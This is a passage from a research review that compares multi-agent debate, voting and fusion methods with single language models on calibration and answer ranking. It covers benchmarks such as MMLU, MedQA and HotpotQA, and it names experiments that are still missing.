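Fusion improved the ranking of answers and the Brier score on every dataset and changed accuracy by less than two points. Plain debate lowered accuracy on four datasets. On MMLU, however, debate had better accuracy and Brier scores than fusion. With stated confidence, it also improved the ranking of MMLU answers by 8.4 points, compared with 4.0 for fusion.

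Letting agents debate only when their first answers differ avoids most of debate's losses. Fusion still beat this stronger baseline in ranking, by a median of 2.4 points using token probabilities and 2.2 points using stated confidence.

Fusion had a better Brier score than a single agent in 29 of 30 model pairs with token probabilities and in all 30 with stated confidence. The median gain was small, about 0.008 in both cases. These pairs share models and test questions, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent experiments would.

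The choice of calibration method can matter more than adding a second agent. Before temperature scaling, Elahi and colleagues passed each model's confidence through beta calibration, a fitted function with three parameters. The single agent's Brier score on BoolQ was 0.154 with both steps and 0.254 with temperature scaling alone, which is slightly worse than giving every answer 50% confidence. The token probabilities were probably far too low, and temperature scaling cannot raise a confidence from below 50% to above it. Adding beta calibration improved the score by 0.100, while fusion with the second agent improved it by 0.022.

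The debate method used more model calls than the single-agent baseline. Two agents each answer before and after the debate, which gives four answers compared with the single agent's one, and Elahi and colleagues sampled each of these three times. A single agent with four times as many samples might close some of the gap.

### DiscoUQ and CAGE-CAL against a scaled vote share

Huang and colleagues, who developed CAGE-CAL, tested several methods on the same panels of four small open-weight models. Every method scores the same answer, the panel's most common one, so the methods' AUROCs are comparable. The results are averages over five benchmarks and five communication patterns.

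| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, raw | 18.0% | 0.728 | 0.190 |
| Vote share, Platt scaling | 8.2% | 0.728 | 0.148 |
| Vote share, scaling-binning | 7.0% | 0.726 | 0.150 |
| DiscoUQ | 7.1% | 0.735 | 0.144 |
| Collaborative Calibration, simulated | 22.5% | 0.717 | 0.230 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6% | 0.836 | 0.112 |

Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, reduced ECE from the raw vote share's level by 90% as much as DiscoUQ did. Scaling-binning, which fits a similar function and then replaces the scores in each bin with their average, matched DiscoUQ's ECE. DiscoUQ's features raised AUROC by 0.007 and improved the Brier score by 0.004 over Platt scaling. Scaling the vote share therefore provides most of DiscoUQ's calibration gain without analyzing the agents' reasoning.

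CAGE-CAL's lead comes mainly from better discrimination, which scaling cannot provide. Its lead in both AUROC and Brier score varies by benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, its Brier score was 0.093, compared with 0.180 for Platt-scaled vote share. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.043 and 0.044. Platt scaling used 100 labelled questions per benchmark, while DiscoUQ and CAGE-CAL used another 300 for training.

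The row for Collaborative Calibration reports results for a simulated version, not the method that Yang and colleagues proposed. Huang and colleagues gave one model the panel's answers and told it to imagine a discussion among experts before stating a probability. No agents exchanged arguments or searched for evidence, and nobody fitted the probability on labelled questions. The largest share of the error came from TruthfulQA, where the simulation had an ECE of 52.9% and panels were right on about a fifth of the questions.

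The test of DiverseAgentEntropy has a similar problem. The method's AUROC was 0.719, almost identical to that of ordinary answer entropy on every benchmark. The original method varies the question before collecting answers, so the close agreement suggests that this version reused the panel's existing answers.

CAGE-CAL stayed well calibrated on communication patterns absent from the training data, but DiscoUQ did not. DiscoUQ still ranked answers about as well as before (AUROC 0.723), but its ECE rose to 15.8%, not much better than that of raw vote share in the main test. Jiang's transfer test between benchmarks measured only AUROC, so it could have missed a similar loss of calibration. Huang and colleagues did not test scaled vote share on new communication patterns. Its fitted function could also become miscalibrated there, because communication changes how often a given majority is right.

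All these results compare ways of estimating a panel's confidence. Vote share, scaled or not, needs every agent's answer, so it is a panel baseline rather than a single-model one. The paper compares a single agent with a panel on accuracy but not on calibration. A single agent was right on 54.7% of questions, and a vote among 20 independent agents was right on 64.3%.

Choosing answers by CAGE-CAL's confidence can also improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran all five communication patterns on each question and chose the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL confidence, accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed pattern on each benchmark. But this requires running five panels per question, so the natural comparison would be a single panel with five times as many agents.

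### Self-checks and specialists on medical questions

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) tested self-checking and multiple specialists separately. The specialists are four copies of Qwen2.5 7B, prompted as experts in respiratory medicine, cardiology, neurology and gastroenterology.

In the self-check, a specialist turns its own explanation into four factual questions. It answers them once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If $I$ is the share of questions on which the two answers differ, the new confidence is

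$$S = C(1-I),$$

where $C$ is the confidence it first stated. A specialist that states 90% and contradicts itself on one question of four ends up with 67.5%. The panel then chooses the answer with the highest total of these scores.

The table covers 250 questions from MedQA, which describes patients' cases, and 250 from MedMCQA, which tests recall of specialised facts.

| System | Calls per question | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: average confidence | MedQA: ECE | MedQA: AUROC | MedMCQA: ECE | MedMCQA: AUROC |
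|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 1 | 54.4% | 89.9% | 0.355 | 0.574 | 0.469 | 0.536 |
| One specialist, self-check | 4 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 | 0.271 | 0.503 |
| Four specialists | 4 | 57.2% | 90.5% | 0.336 | 0.587 | 0.433 | 0.562 |
| Four specialists, self-checks | 16 | 59.2% | 56.9% | 0.091 | 0.630 | 0.176 | 0.594 |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison in the experiment because they use the same model and the same number of calls. Using all four calls for one self-checking specialist cut the ECE roughly in half, while dividing them among four specialists hardly changed it but gave slightly better accuracy and ranking. The self-check also ran in less than half the time on MedQA (207 minutes against 464).

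The self-check reduces the ECE largely by lowering confidence overall. Its formula can never raise a confidence score, and on MedQA it lowered confidence too far, leaving the average 12 points below accuracy. On MedMCQA, average confidence (46.0%) was close to accuracy (42.8%), but the ECE was still 0.271 and the AUROC was no better than chance. The specialist was overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

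The full system had the best ECE on both sets. This may be partly because the panel favours answers with high scores, which raises average confidence after the self-check has pushed it too low. On MedMCQA, adding self-checks to the four specialists also lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%, because a specialist can be consistently wrong about a fact and still get a high score.

Martinez attributes the better ranking to the panel, but the evidence for this is weak. On MedQA, specialists without self-checks raised the AUROC by only 0.013, and the confidence intervals for the single specialist (0.533 to 0.616) and the full system (0.561 to 0.699) overlap. In a smaller test on 100 MedQA questions, one specialist with a self-check had the highest AUROC (0.678). The MedMCQA intervals are unreliable, since the one for the single specialist's ECE (0.319 to 0.439) excludes the reported value of 0.469.

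The choice of questions favours any method that lowers confidence. Most of the questions Martinez selected were ones on which the specialists had disagreed in a quick first pass. The specialists have low accuracy on such questions but still state about 90% confidence. On ordinary questions, lowering their confidence by the same amount could make them underconfident, and Martinez warns against extending the results beyond the selected set.

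The paper includes no baseline with post-hoc calibration, because the method is meant for settings without labelled questions. Where labels exist, always stating the specialist's overall accuracy would already give an ECE near zero on similar questions. Martinez also notes that the paper does not compare the full system with repeated sampling at equal computation. The system's benefit could therefore come from making 16 calls rather than from how it uses them.

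### Debate and voting at equal cost

Experiments on accuracy suggest that this concern is justified. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on a test of everyday knowledge, but it had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent samples from the same model. Debate and the majority vote generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents reread one another's answers in every round.

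*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise found that debate between open-weight models only slightly beat voting on average when both had the same budget. Neither experiment measured calibration. Even if debate leaves accuracy unchanged, it could improve calibration, or worsen it by increasing agreement on wrong answers.

The case for combining different models is stronger, because Hamidieh and colleagues improved the ranking of answers without using more samples. However, they did not test calibration.

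### Confidence during longer tasks

Agents increasingly carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching for several documents before answering. Confidence estimates are useful during such a task because a person or program could still stop or redirect the agent. An agent can be calibrated at each step but miscalibrated about the whole task, because the chance of overall success also depends on how errors at different steps are related. If each of two steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 81% when the errors are independent and 90% when the steps always succeed or fail together.

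*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of confidence in single agents. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5 32B had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The table pools all steps.

| Estimate | Fitted on labelled runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
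|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | No | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability, isotonic regression | Yes | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of the confidences in each step | No | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Number of steps taken so far | Yes | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

A formula based only on the number of steps the agent had taken had a lower ECE and a better Brier score than the agent's stated probability, but the formula had the advantage of labelled data. After isotonic regression on the same data, the stated probability had the lower ECE, though the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely (0.017 to 0.133 and 0.025 to 0.127). Much of the apparent failure of the agent's confidence was therefore in the scale of its stated probabilities, which recalibration can correct.

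Pooling the steps also hid a large drift in calibration. The stated probability averaged 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Part of this drift occurs because hard questions take longer. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while runs that reached the limit succeeded 13% of the time. The agent did not lower its confidence nearly enough as a run continued.

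Lin and colleagues also tested a frontier model on the same questions. They tested other open-weight models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps. Across these settings, stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step count. They present the experiments as showing how to measure calibration over a task rather than ranking methods, and they did not test panels.

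### Comparisons that are still missing

The most important missing test would compare a panel with a single model trained for calibration, giving both the same token budget. The single model could be Qwen3 8B trained with RLCR, whose reward scores both correctness and stated confidence. It would draw as many samples as that budget allows. Both systems would use the same labelled questions for post-hoc calibration and then answer questions from a benchmark new to both.

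Pandey and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like comparison. They compared a tuned Gemma model with a debate among tuned agents on image questions, but the debate used several models and many more calls. Zhu and colleagues also trained their agents for calibration but reported no calibration results for the panel as a whole.

A comparison at equal compute should include the compute used for training. Suppose a five-agent panel needs four more answers per question than a single model, and training the single model takes as much compute as generating a million answers. Beyond 250,000 questions, the single model uses less compute in total, even with training included. A company that answers millions of similar questions might prefer to train one model, while someone with a few hundred questions and no access to the weights might prefer a panel.

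Tests on frontier models are also missing. The panels in the calibration comparisons above used GPT-3.5 or open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to frontier models, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which would leave a mixed panel less to gain. Existing benchmarks are also too easy for testing frontier models. A model that is right on 98% of 500 questions makes only ten errors, too few to compare two methods reliably.

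Long tasks raise a further problem for panels, because agents can take different routes to the same goal. Votes for B and C on a multiple-choice question conflict, but two agents that search for different documents may both be making progress, so disagreement about the next step does not necessarily indicate an error. A panel could run the whole task several times and compare only the results, but that multiplies the computation for every step and gives no warning until the runs have finished. A useful experiment would compare such a panel with a single agent whose stated confidence had been fitted separately for early and late steps.
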